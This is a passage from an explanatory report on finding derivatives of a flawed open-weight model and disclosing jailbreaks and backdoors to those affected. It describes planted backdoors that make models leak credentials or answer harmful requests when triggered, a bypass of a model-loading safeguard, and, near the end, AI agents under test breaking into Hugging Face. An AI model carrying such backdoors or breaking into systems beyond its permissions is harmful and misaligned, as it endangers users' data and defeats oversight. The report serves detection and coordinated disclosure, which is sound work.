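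### When nobody knows the trigger

The calculation for zero failures assumes that the test set can bring out the flaw. With a backdoor, that requires the trigger.

ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (6 October 2026) describes how the security company added a backdoor to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for less than $50. The altered model behaved correctly on all 50 ordinary tasks, and the backdoor fired on all 50 tasks that contained the trigger. When ProjectDiscovery ran the model inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and supplied the trigger, the model sent out the coding project's credentials. ProjectDiscovery sells security testing, so it gains when buyers worry about backdoors, but its result is in line with the academic work. A buyer who ran only ordinary tasks would have missed the backdoor, however many they ran, because the attacker had trained the model to behave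 normally without the trigger.

In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured the same gap with harmful requests. Some recent open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, have a built-in memory, a large table of learned values that the model looks up as it reads. The researchers planted a backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by changing 0.019% of its parameters, all in the part that feeds the memory into the rest of the network. They trained a separate copy for each of two public sets of harmful requests.

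| Test set | Harmful answers with the trigger | Harmful answers without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 47.8% | 0.9% |
| AdvBench | 64.0% | 0.0% |

An investigator who ran AdvBench in the normal way would have found nothing wrong.

Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. Three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can make a trillion sequences, and trying them all on one model at 1,000 tests a second would take nearly 32 years. The trigger also doesn't have to be a phrase. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from another security company, AISLE, describes triggers that are types of situation, which the model recognises from many small cues, so there is no text to search for. AISLE planted the same backdoor in five models and reported the same outcome in every one it checked.

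Scanners try to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced such a scanner in February. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), it works because poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments, scores each one by whether it produces the internal patterns typical of a trigger, and returns a ranked list of candidate triggers.

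Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner won't find every kind of backdoor. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, and it needs the model's files, so customers of a hosted model can't use it. Backdoors that stay inactive until the model is modified are a further problem for any scanner. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes one such attack, BadBone, which targets image-recognition models. Before a user adapted the model to a new task, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time, the same as in a clean model. Afterwards it worked about 99% of the time. Most of the poisoned models passed six published defences. If a scanner finds a likely trigger, investigators can test it, but a clean scan is weak evidence that a model is safe.

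Checking where the files came from helps more than testing how the model behaves. In joint guidance described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia recommend this check as the first step because testing can show how a model behaves but not what it is. A cryptographic signature lets a user confirm that a file is the one the developer published. Fogel and colleagues offer a similar check that compares a model with a trusted copy before loading it. They warn that checking only the main network would miss a change to the memory.

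Both checks detect only tampering that happens after publication. If the attacker poisoned the base model before its release, the signed copy is poisoned too. Fine-tuned derivatives differ from their base for legitimate reasons, so a mismatch does not prove tampering.

If investigators do learn the trigger, they can add it to the test set and sample the derivatives as they would for a jailbreak. They should include variations, because Microsoft found that partial or approximate versions of a trigger can also work. But a clean result covers only that trigger. When Huang and colleagues trained models to ignore one known trigger, the training also disabled 52 of the 60 other backdoors planted alongside it, but eight still worked. Anyone who owns a derivative of a backdoored model should therefore treat the derivative as affected even after a clean test.

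## Finding the derivatives, declared and undeclared

A warning helps only the owners it reaches, so the developer needs a list of the models and products derived from its model. The easiest place to look is in existing records. Testing models can also find derivatives that nobody recorded, but it takes far more work and produces false matches.

### Base-model fields and model trees

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name its parent in the model card's header. The site turns this entry into a tag that also gives the kind of derivation, such as fine-tuning or quantisation. It uses the tags to show a *model tree* for each family, and Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from them. A developer can find the declared derivatives by collecting every model that names the flawed one as its parent, then every model that names one of those, and so on until no new models turn up.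 A short program could list the 3,000 declared derivatives in the invented incident this way.

Most uploaders leave the base-model field blank. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, checked all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found usable base-model information in only 25.8%. It was missing from 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth and from more than 88% of the least downloaded models. Some blanks are correct because original models have no parent, but Lan and colleagues class 99.6% of the platform's models as fine-tuned. The records do not seem to be improving, since Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of models named a parent.

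When a publisher leaves the field blank, the tree can omit that model's descendants as well as the model itself. Two Granite 3.1 derivatives have descendants of their own. If the publishers of those two had left the field blank, IBM's tree would have shown only 16 of the 146 derivatives.

An entry can also be wrong. Lan and colleagues report that users often copy the header from another repository, or edit it so that it misstates the model's lineage. The owner of a derivative with the wrong parent in its header will miss the warning meant for them, and may get one about a model they didn't build on.

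### Card text, names and licences

The text of a model card may name the base model even when the header does not. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derivatives whose parents were known, using cards without their headers. A simple program listed every model name in a card in order of appearance. It found the right base model for 54.3% of the derivatives, nearly always as the first name in the card.

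A developer can search the text of model cards for its model's name with little extra work. The search will probably do worse on derivatives whose base-model field is blank, because a publisher who skipped the field may have skipped the description too. Laufer and colleagues found no card for about a third of models, and Horwitz and colleagues found none for more than half.

Some licences require a derivative's name to show where it came from. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who distributes a model built with it to start the new model's name with "Llama". The rule works only if publishers follow it, and most licences have no such rule. According to Laufer and colleagues, permissive licences, mainly Apache and MIT, make up over 60% of those that publishers report on Hugging Face, and neither Apache nor MIT requires a derivative to have a particular name.

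Inconsistent naming also makes a model's lineage hard to trace. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) compares people who publish models on Hugging Face with people who use them in projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The problem affected 26.0% of the publishers and 23.2% of the users. Both groups checked a base model by its metadata and reputation, without inspecting the model itself, so a wrong name can easily pass from one project to the next.

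### AI bills of materials

An *AI bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its datasets and licence. It extends the software bills of materials that were little help in the Log4j search.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports on bills generated for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The bills were made with a free tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The tool reads a model's public page, fills in the bill and scores its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7. All the bills gave the model's name and version, but only 39% listed any datasets. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were meaningful and the rest were placeholder text.

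None of the fields that Erfan and colleagues counted gives the base model, so a bill of materials with a good score may be useless for tracing a flaw. A tool that works from a public page can also report only what the uploader wrote there.

A downstream provider can write a better bill of materials for its product, because it knows which model file the product loads. Erfan and colleagues also describe tools such as AIBoMGen, which writes and signs the bill during training, recording the datasets and file fingerprints at that point. But even a careful provider can list only what its supplier disclosed. The firm selling the insurance assistant would list the quantised copy it downloaded, and could trace that copy back to Alibaba only if the person who uploaded it had recorded where it came from.

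Investigators can also read the technical reports that developers publish for the best-known models. *Model Maps* (2026) did this by hand for 15 model families from 13 organisations, tracing the earlier models and other artifacts that were used to build each. A report may mention a dependency that no base-model field would show, such as training data written by another model. Reading reports by hand is too slow for thousands of small derivatives, and most of those have no technical report.

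### Customer lists, and products that did not name their base

The operator of a hosted model knows which accounts call the model because it bills them. Operators keep these customer lists private, so outsiders can't check how complete they are. The lists also cover only direct customers, so when a customer is a downstream provider, the operator will not know which deployers use that provider's product.

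A developer that publishes open weights has a customer list only if it also sells licences or services, and another company may hold part of that list. The Chinese firm Moonshot was in this position when the US company Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its AI coding product Cursor, in March 2026.

Cursor's announcement of its Composer 2 coding model did not mention a base model. Within hours, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, a developer called Fynn found the internal name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in responses from Cursor's servers. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), however, Kimi employees made the discovery.

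Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi model. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the computing work behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and that Cursor did the rest. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to name the base next time. Moonshot welcomed the news and said Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks, a company that runs models for others. Cursor built its next version on the same Kimi model and spent 85% of the computing budget on its own further training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.

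If someone had found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5 on the day Composer 2 launched, Cursor's customers would not have known that a warning about it applied to them. Moonshot could probably have reached Cursor through Fireworks, but a member of the public searching for affected products would have had only one clue, the leftover name in the server's responses, which Cursor could have changed.

A US congressional investigation later documented Cursor's dependence and that of two other companies, Airbnb and DoorDash. Airbnb told two House committees that it uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash, a food delivery company, said it had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three companies said they choose models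 by performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Cursor also told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

### Comparing weights

When records don't show where a suspect model came from, investigators can test the model directly. If its weights are public, they can start with the configuration file, which gives the number and size of the model's layers. Fine-tuning normally leaves these dimensions unchanged, so a model with different ones is unlikely to be an ordinary fine-tune of the base. Matching dimensions are weak evidence of descent, because developers often copy each other's designs.

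Investigators then line up the two sets of weights and measure the distance between them. Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only a little, whereas a model trained from scratch ends up with quite different weights, even if its design is the same.

The distance between two models' weights shows that they are related, but not which came first. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) adds a second score, also calculated from the weights, that estimates the direction. The researchers tested the method on five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose model cards describe the true order, and it recovered every link in the family tree except one. They had to decide how to interpret the direction score, because it changes one way when training makes a model more general and the opposite way when training specialises it.

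In an incident, the developer already knows that its own model is the root of the family tree. Recovering the whole tree is still useful because it shows which derivatives have derivatives of their own, and therefore which publishers could pass a warning on.

A model's closest match is not always its parent. Lan and colleagues measured how much space they could save by storing each of five variants of a small Qwen model as a set of differences from another model. Storing the differences from the original base saved 29%, and choosing the best match for each variant saved 47%. For four parts of one Qwen model, the best matches were in four different models. A close match can therefore identify the family of a suspected derivative, which may be enough for a warning, without showing its line of descent within that family.

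Merging makes derivatives harder to trace because a merged model has several parents. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) warns that current methods of reconstructing family trees become unreliable when developers merge models. Horwitz and colleagues found that merging is about 35 times more common among language models than among image models, and that merged language models have 30% more influence, measured by downloads of their descendants, than their unmerged siblings.

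Someone can hide a model's origin without making the model worse. Horwitz and colleagues point out that reordering the units inside a layer changes the weight file but not the model's answers. A simple comparison would then make the two files look unrelated. The defence against inherited jailbreaks that Tan and colleagues proposed uses the same trick, so this kind of search would also miss the model of an honest owner who adopted it. Comparing weights does not work at all for distilled models.

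Comparing weights also means moving a lot of data. The 2,890 models in Lan and colleagues' random sample took up about 40 terabytes, or roughly 14 gigabytes each. At that size, comparing one flawed base with 2 million listed models would mean reading about 28 petabytes. Comparing every model on Hugging Face with every other would take about 3.8 trillion comparisons.

A platform could reduce this work. Lan and colleagues calculate a compact fingerprint for each part of a model when it arrives, and can then estimate how similar two models are without reopening the full files. They built this to save storage and did not test how well it identifies ancestry. A platform that kept such fingerprints could still quickly shortlist a flawed model's relatives, which no outside investigator can do.

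### Comparing answers

Some suspects are available only as a service, as Composer 2 was. Investigators can then send questions and study the replies. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test for this situation. It works as follows:

1. The investigators write prompts that stop in the middle of a sentence, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". They avoid prompts with an obvious next word.
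2. They send each prompt to the suspect, the base model and a set of *control models*, which are unrelated to the suspect but similar in purpose to the base.
3. They record the first word, or piece of a word, that each model adds.
4. They calculate how often the suspect agrees with the base model, and how often it agrees with each control.
5. They report a match only if the suspect agrees with the base significantly more often than with every control. A statistical correction keeps the overall risk of a match by pure chance at 5% or less.

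The controls are necessary because unrelated models often agree, so no fixed level of agreement would distinguish derived models from unrelated ones. In one of the researchers' collections, pairs of base models gave the same next word on 33% of prompts on average, and the medium and large versions of GPT-2 did so on 64%.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections of Hugging Face models. One had 100 derivatives of ten popular models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The other had 531 smaller models, including 383 derivatives. The method had to identify the right parent among all the base models in the collection. *Precision* is the share of reported matches that were correct, and *recall* is the share of true derivatives that the method found.

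| Prompts per model | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89% for the larger models and 82% for the smaller ones. Using more prompts raises recall but lowers precision, because it also exposes slight resemblances between models that merely had similar training.

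The researchers cut the number of prompts from 3,000 to 500, with little or no loss of accuracy, by choosing those on which the known models disagreed most. Investigators tracing one flawed base can also reuse the answers from the base and the controls, so they need new answers only from each suspect model. Even so, sending 500 prompts to each of 2 million models means a billion prompts, and someone would first have to load and run most of those models.

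The choice of controls matters greatly. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised models for subjects such as medicine and programming. A medical model may resemble a medical base because both use the same vocabulary, and only a medical control would reveal this. A control that is itself an undeclared derivative of the base makes true derivatives easier to miss, because it raises the level of agreement they have to beat.

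Nikolić and colleagues did not separately measure how well the test works after heavy fine-tuning. They expect it to miss models whose owners trained them extensively on large and varied data, changed their structure or deliberately disguised them. Even among the public derivatives they tested, the closest match was not the true parent in 7% of cases for the larger models and 11% for the smaller ones. All the models they tested were also far smaller than Kimi K2.5, so it is unclear whether the test would recognise a model like Composer 2, for which Cursor did most of the training itself.

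The version of the test that searches several candidate parents could miss merged models. It identifies only one parent, and only when the model resembles that candidate clearly more than all the others. A merge that resembled two candidates equally could therefore fail the test, even though it descended from both. Investigators who suspect a merge should test each possible parent separately and leave the other out of the controls.

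### False matches in a large search

Derivatives were common in the researchers' collections, making up 72% of the 531 smaller models. But on a whole platform, the derivatives of any one base model are rare, so false matches can outnumber true ones even when the test makes few mistakes.

Suppose the public repository in the invented incident lists 2 million models. Of these, 3,000 are declared derivatives of the flawed base, 2,000 are undeclared derivatives and 1,995,000 are unrelated to it. Investigators run a provenance test on every model that does not declare the base. The test finds 90% of derivatives and wrongly flags one unrelated model in a thousand.

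| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undeclared derivatives | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Unrelated models | 1,995 | 1,993,005 | 1,995,000 |
| All models tested | 3,795 | 1,993,205 | 1,997,000 |

The test wrongly flags only 1 in every 1,000 unrelated models, but just 47% of the models it flags are derivatives, so the owner of a flagged model is slightly more likely to be unaffected than affected.

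A false-positive rate of 0.1% is also hard to demonstrate. When Nikolić and colleagues specified the suspected parent, the test's precision came very close to 100%, but their larger set of trials included only 383 false pairings. By the rule of three used earlier for clean samples, even no errors in 383 pairings is compatible with a false-positive rate of about 0.8%, which would produce more than 15,000 false matches in the invented search. To support a figure of 0.1%, investigators would need to test about 3,000 unrelated models without a mistake.

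Investigators can reduce false matches by testing only models with the same dimensions as the base. Suppose all 2,000 undeclared derivatives have those dimensions, but only 100,000 of the unrelated models do. A test that catches 90% of derivatives and wrongly flags 0.1% of unrelated models would then give 1,800 true matches and 100 false ones, so about 95% of the flagged models would be derivatives. In practice, the filter would miss any derivative whose maker had changed its dimensions.

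They can also run a different kind of test on the flagged models. If a comparison of weights confirmed 95% of the 1,800 true matches and wrongly confirmed 1% of the 1,995 false ones, 1,710 derivatives and about 20 unrelated models would remain. The comparison would miss 90 derivatives, in addition to the 200 that the first test missed. Repeating the first test with new prompts would help much less, because many of the false matches are models that do answer like the base.

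The certainty investigators need depends on what they will do with the result. If the match is false, asking an owner to run a jailbreak test would waste a few hours of the owner's time, but removing the model from the platform would break the products of people who had done nothing wrong, so removal requires much stronger evidence.

### Copies that no search sees

All these methods work best on publicly listed models. Horwitz and colleagues say that private repositories in companies and research laboratories contain many more models. A firm can download a base model once, fine-tune it on its own servers and never upload the result. The developer sees at most one more download, and cannot tell who made it unless it requires people to register first. If the firm downloaded its copy from another publisher, the developer does not see the download at all.

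Usage figures also miss these copies. Uren cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of the text its American users sent went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The congressional report warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because a company that runs a model on its own machines does not appear in OpenRouter's billing records.

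Investigators can sometimes test a private model through the product that contains it. But Nikolić and colleagues' test requires that investigators be able to send any prompt and see the next word, which many products do not allow. An insurance assistant following its maker's instructions, for example, may respond to half a sentence about scholars by asking for a policy number instead of continuing the sentence. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally.

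The House committees found out what Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor were using through written answers, documents and briefings during a seven-month investigation. A developer with an urgent flaw in its model has neither the time nor the legal powers of Congress, so for private copies it has to rely on the holders to check their own systems.

Some firms could quickly find out whether they hold a flawed model. DoorDash told the committees that it checks model files against cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints of the files. If a developer published the hashes of the affected files, DoorDash could compare them with its own. That would not help a firm that had fine-tuned its copy, because fine-tuning changes the file and so its hash.

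## Reporting a flaw and warning those who depend on the model

A warning about a base model usually goes from whoever finds the flaw to the developer, then to the downstream providers the developer can reach, and then from those providers to the deployers. As with the Log4j fix, a delay at one step delays everyone after it.

### What the finder sends

People who find a flaw in an AI model often have no obvious way to report it. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly covered AI security in their disclosure documents.

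Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, called for a standard flaw report, disclosure programmes that protect testers from legal action, and better ways of passing reports to everyone they concern. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, list what the report should contain:

- the system tested, and when
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
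- the policies that the flaw violates
- tags that help the recipient decide how urgent it is
- for flaws in a model's answers, how often the bad answers appear

Unlike most software bug reports, a report of a model flaw needs to include how often the flaw occurs, because a single harmful answer may be one of the ordinary mistakes expected from any model. In the invented incident, the researcher might report that the base model complied at least once with 80 of 100 harmful requests when each was tried 30 times, and attach the settings so that the developer can repeat the test.

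Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 existing reporting forms. Most have a field for the model's name and little else about the system. Developers told the researchers they also need the version, the tester's location and how the tester accessed the model, because one model can run in many products. Someone reporting a flaw in open weights should also name the exact file and the program that ran it, since a quantised copy from another publisher may behave differently from the original.

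Some evidence should never go into a report. If a model produces sexual images of children, possessing or submitting the output may be a crime. Few of the 12 forms give any guidance on this.

### Protecting the finder and settling disputes

A developer's terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and sending a hosted model thousands of test prompts may count as the second. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the published rules for testing. They also want reporting systems that let researchers stay anonymous and follow the progress of a repair. Many companies offer only an email address, and only 3 of the 12 forms allow anonymity.

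Cattell and colleagues paid more attention to disagreements. A company can reject a valid report by claiming that the errors fall within its normal range, which outsiders often cannot check. A finder can also publish results that look damning but reveal no real flaw. Their 2024 proposal has five parts:

- The developer publishes an extended model card that states the model's purpose and limits, so that both sides can judge whether a behaviour falls outside them.
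- The stated scope widens when people commonly use the model in ways the developer did not foresee.
- An independent panel settles disputes.
- An automated process helps to reproduce reported flaws.
- A public catalogue lists the confirmed ones under the name Common Flaws and Exposures.

By late 2026 developers had adopted only parts of this. Model cards are common, but few state a scope precisely enough to settle a dispute. The panel and the catalogue still appear to be only proposals. The closest working equivalent is in software, where MITRE, a US non-profit, manages the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and handles disputes over its entries. A panel would help little when a developer does not reply, as in Mindgard's case with Moonshot.

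### What each recipient needs

Once the developer has confirmed the flaw, it has to rewrite the finder's report for people with other jobs to do.

| Sender | Recipient | What the message should contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finder | Developer | System and version, steps to reproduce, frequency, any plans to publish |
| Developer | Downstream provider | Affected names, versions and file fingerprints; a test; what is known about derivatives; interim controls; permission to pass the warning on |
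| Downstream provider | Deployer | Product name and version, test result for that product, what the provider has changed, what the deployer has to do |

The insurer in the earlier example knows its claims assistant by brand name, so a notice that names only Qwen2.5-7B would mean nothing to its staff. The firm that sells the assistant has to explain that it is built on that model. The firm should also tell the insurer when the assistant passes the test, because an insurer that has seen the flaw in the news can't otherwise know whether the product is safe or the firm just hasn't sent a warning.

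Software suppliers have the same difficulty, because a flaw in one component may not affect every product that contains it. The CVE Program's newsletter *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot to address this, in which selected suppliers can add information about their own products to the public record of a flaw. A similar record for models would let the publisher of each derivative add its own test result.

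Those who depend on the model should also report back to its developer. If the insurer finds attempts to use the jailbreak in its logs, the developer needs to know that attackers have it, because that may change what the developer publishes and when.

### Coordination centres

A developer cannot send a private warning to people it doesn't know about. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive each report and pass it to data suppliers, developers, model platforms, app makers and government agencies, and then, after a delay, to the public. The centre would also set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

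*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a centre could distribute reports by subscription. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3". A company that has privately fine-tuned Llama 3.3 could subscribe to the same tag and receive warnings without telling Meta that it uses the model. Warnings would then reach the owners of some private copies that no search can find, provided those owners know which base model they have.

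No organisation yet does all of this, but several accept reports. The table gives Longpre and colleagues' findings for six of the 12 forms in their FLARE-AI survey. AVID is a public database of AI vulnerabilities, and CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has long coordinated the disclosure of software flaws.

| Recipient | Systems covered | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields |
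| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Its own | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Its own | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 |
| AVID | Any | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | 13–19 |
| CERT/CC | Any | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | All incidents | 15 | 53 |
| CISA | Any | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 |

A researcher whose jailbreak works on models from four companies may have to fill in four forms. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw.

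Longpre and colleagues' own system, FLARE-AI, lets a researcher write one report and send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The report has six required fields. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, because a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Several organisations have committed to connecting to it, but in June 2026 it was still a demonstration. It is designed to reach developers, and Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that pass from model to model through fine-tuning. In the invented incident, it could deliver the researcher's report to the developer, but not the developer's warning to the owners of 3,000 derivatives.

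The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, had one representative among the 49 experts consulted, and none of the 12 forms is the Forum's. A body like this could share a jailbreak among a few large companies, but most publishers of derivatives are not members.

Government schemes are either unfinished or address a different problem. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI information-sharing centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a senior CISA official described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. The US government has since created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that shares its findings through a Carnegie Mellon platform. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle handles software vulnerabilities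 that AI systems discover, which leaves out flaws in the models themselves. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said the government's promises for it were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would take confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses and promptly notify affected organisations. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs supports the idea in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* because, when a model misuses access, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". The alliance launched in July without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to Straight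 Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*, so flaws in some of the most widely used hosted models might never reach the exchange.

### How a software flaw travels

Software flaws have an established reporting route, which was used in 2026 for bugs in Hugging Face's diffusers library. The library runs image, video and audio models and is downloaded about 7 million times a month. Its users can block any code that comes with a model unless they have approved it. Zaban and Shani (2026) explain in *FaceHugger* how they and another researcher found ways around that safeguard, so that just loading a malicious model could run an attacker's code. The bugs were in the library, so owners of legitimate models had nothing to repair.

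| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 March | The security firm Zafran reports two of the bugs to Hugging Face |
| 30 April or 1 May | Hugging Face releases the repaired version, 0.38.0 |
| 7 May | GitHub publishes a security advisory |
| 14 and 20 May | Zafran's two bugs receive public entries in the CVE catalogue |
| 27 July | Zafran publishes its full analysis |

Zafran gives the earlier release date and Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* the later one.

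A *CVE number* identifies a vulnerability in the catalogue that MITRE manages, so that everyone has the same name for the same bug. Vulners, a vulnerability search service, lists 16 related entries for the first diffusers number, including ones in the US and EU databases. Red Hat, a software company, opened its own tracking entry, *Bug 2477491 (CVE-2026-44827)* (2026), on the day the number became public. Some of these records are machine-readable, so a scanner can compare the affected versions with what a company has installed and raise an alert, even if no one at Hugging Face knows the company exists.

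The order of events also protected users, who could install the repair nearly three months before Zafran published its walkthrough. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-44827* (2026) reproduces an earlier catalogue entry, dated 14 May, that explained how one bypass worked, but the repair was already available by then.

### Why flawed weights rarely get a number

A jailbreak in a model's weights normally doesn't get a CVE number, because the CVE catalogue covers security vulnerabilities and developers generally don't count a model's behaviour as one. OpenAI (2025) can issue CVE numbers for its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour, which it handles through separate channels. It also generally doesn't issue numbers for problems on its own servers.

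NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case for this approach. NVIDIA argues that a CVE number is useful when it marks a specific weakness that someone can fix. Nearly any model will fail on some hostile input, so an entry for each jailbreak would only repeat a known fact about all models, and the application around the model is the place to control the risk. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for weights that an attacker has backdoored, because those are identifiable files that users could look up and avoid.

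The CVE Program's AI working group told members in October 2025 that most problems arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves, according to the CVE Board's minutes (2025). The group's draft playbook covers subjects such as unsafe loading of model files. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) classified about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025 and found that 1.57% concerned AI. Most of those were traditional software bugs.

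NVIDIA's argument is strongest for general weaknesses. Many jailbreaks also work on unrelated models, so an entry naming a single base model would wrongly suggest that the others were safe. The argument is weaker when a flaw is specific to one model family. If a jailbreak works on 75% of a model's derivatives and hardly ever on unrelated models, the derivatives' owners could use an identifier to learn that they are affected, even with no patch available. Requiring a comparison with unrelated models before issuing an identifier would keep general weaknesses out of the catalogue.

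Even without a shared catalogue, a developer can number its own notices and publish them in a machine-readable file. Scanners could then match the notices against bills of materials, provided these name the base model.

### When to publish, and how much

Software companies usually ask anyone who finds a flaw to observe an *embargo*, which means keeping quiet about it while the company prepares a repair. OpenAI asks finders not to share details until it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, and then agrees on a publication date with them. This suits a hosted model, because once the operator has repaired its servers, the published details are of little use against that product.

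Open weights have no such moment, because releasing a better version doesn't fix the old copies. A jailbreak posted today will keep working on those copies for as long as people run them, which is a strong reason to keep the prompts secret indefinitely.

Deployers, by contrast, need an early warning. They can add a filter, restrict a product to known customers or switch it off, but only after somebody tells them about the flaw. They have to protect their own copies anyway, so waiting for the developer's repair gains them nothing. A flaw also won't stay secret for long once thousands of owners know about it, as Apache recognised with Log4j, and researchers already post many jailbreaks on social media.

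People who want harmful answers from their own copy of an open-weight model barely need a jailbreak, because they can remove its refusals themselves. The jailbreak prompts are far more useful to someone who can only type into another company's product, such as the insurer's claims assistant. Keeping a jailbreak secret therefore mostly protects deployers, so it makes no sense to withhold the warning from them for the sake of secrecy.

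A developer can warn people about a flaw without publishing the details needed to exploit it. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) takes this approach to flaws in several providers' models. Its public version describes the tests and results but omits high-risk trigger details, while affected providers receive the full transcripts so that they can reproduce the problem. The researchers can also publish a cryptographic commitment, a sealed fingerprint of the restricted files, so that a reviewer can later check that nobody has altered them.

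Limiting who gets the prompts has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide who counts as an affected provider, and a hobbyist with a popular derivative may struggle to prove that they qualify. Owners without the prompts can't test their own copies. The developer could offer to run the test for them, but a firm with a private model may refuse to hand it over. On balance, the developer of an open-weight model should announce a jailbreak and publish interim controls within days, and release the prompts only to owners who ask. If the prompts are already circulating, withholding them hinders only the defenders. Developers therefore need to know whether the finder has published them or is about to, but only two of the 12 forms, CERT/CC's and Google's, include that question.

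If the flaw is a backdoor, the developer should name the affected files at once, because whoever planted it already knows the trigger and owners can stop using the files without knowing the trigger. Publishing the trigger is more dangerous than publishing the details of the xz backdoor was, because anyone can type a phrase, whereas only someone with a secret key could use the xz backdoor. The developer should still give the trigger privately to owners who have to check whether someone has used it against them.

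### What Hugging Face told its users

Model owners also depend on the platforms that store their files. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed attacker actions that ran from 9 to 13 July, according to Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The company published its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July.

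In the notice, Hugging Face told users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, and had checked that its published software was clean. It was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and promised to directly contact anyone affected.

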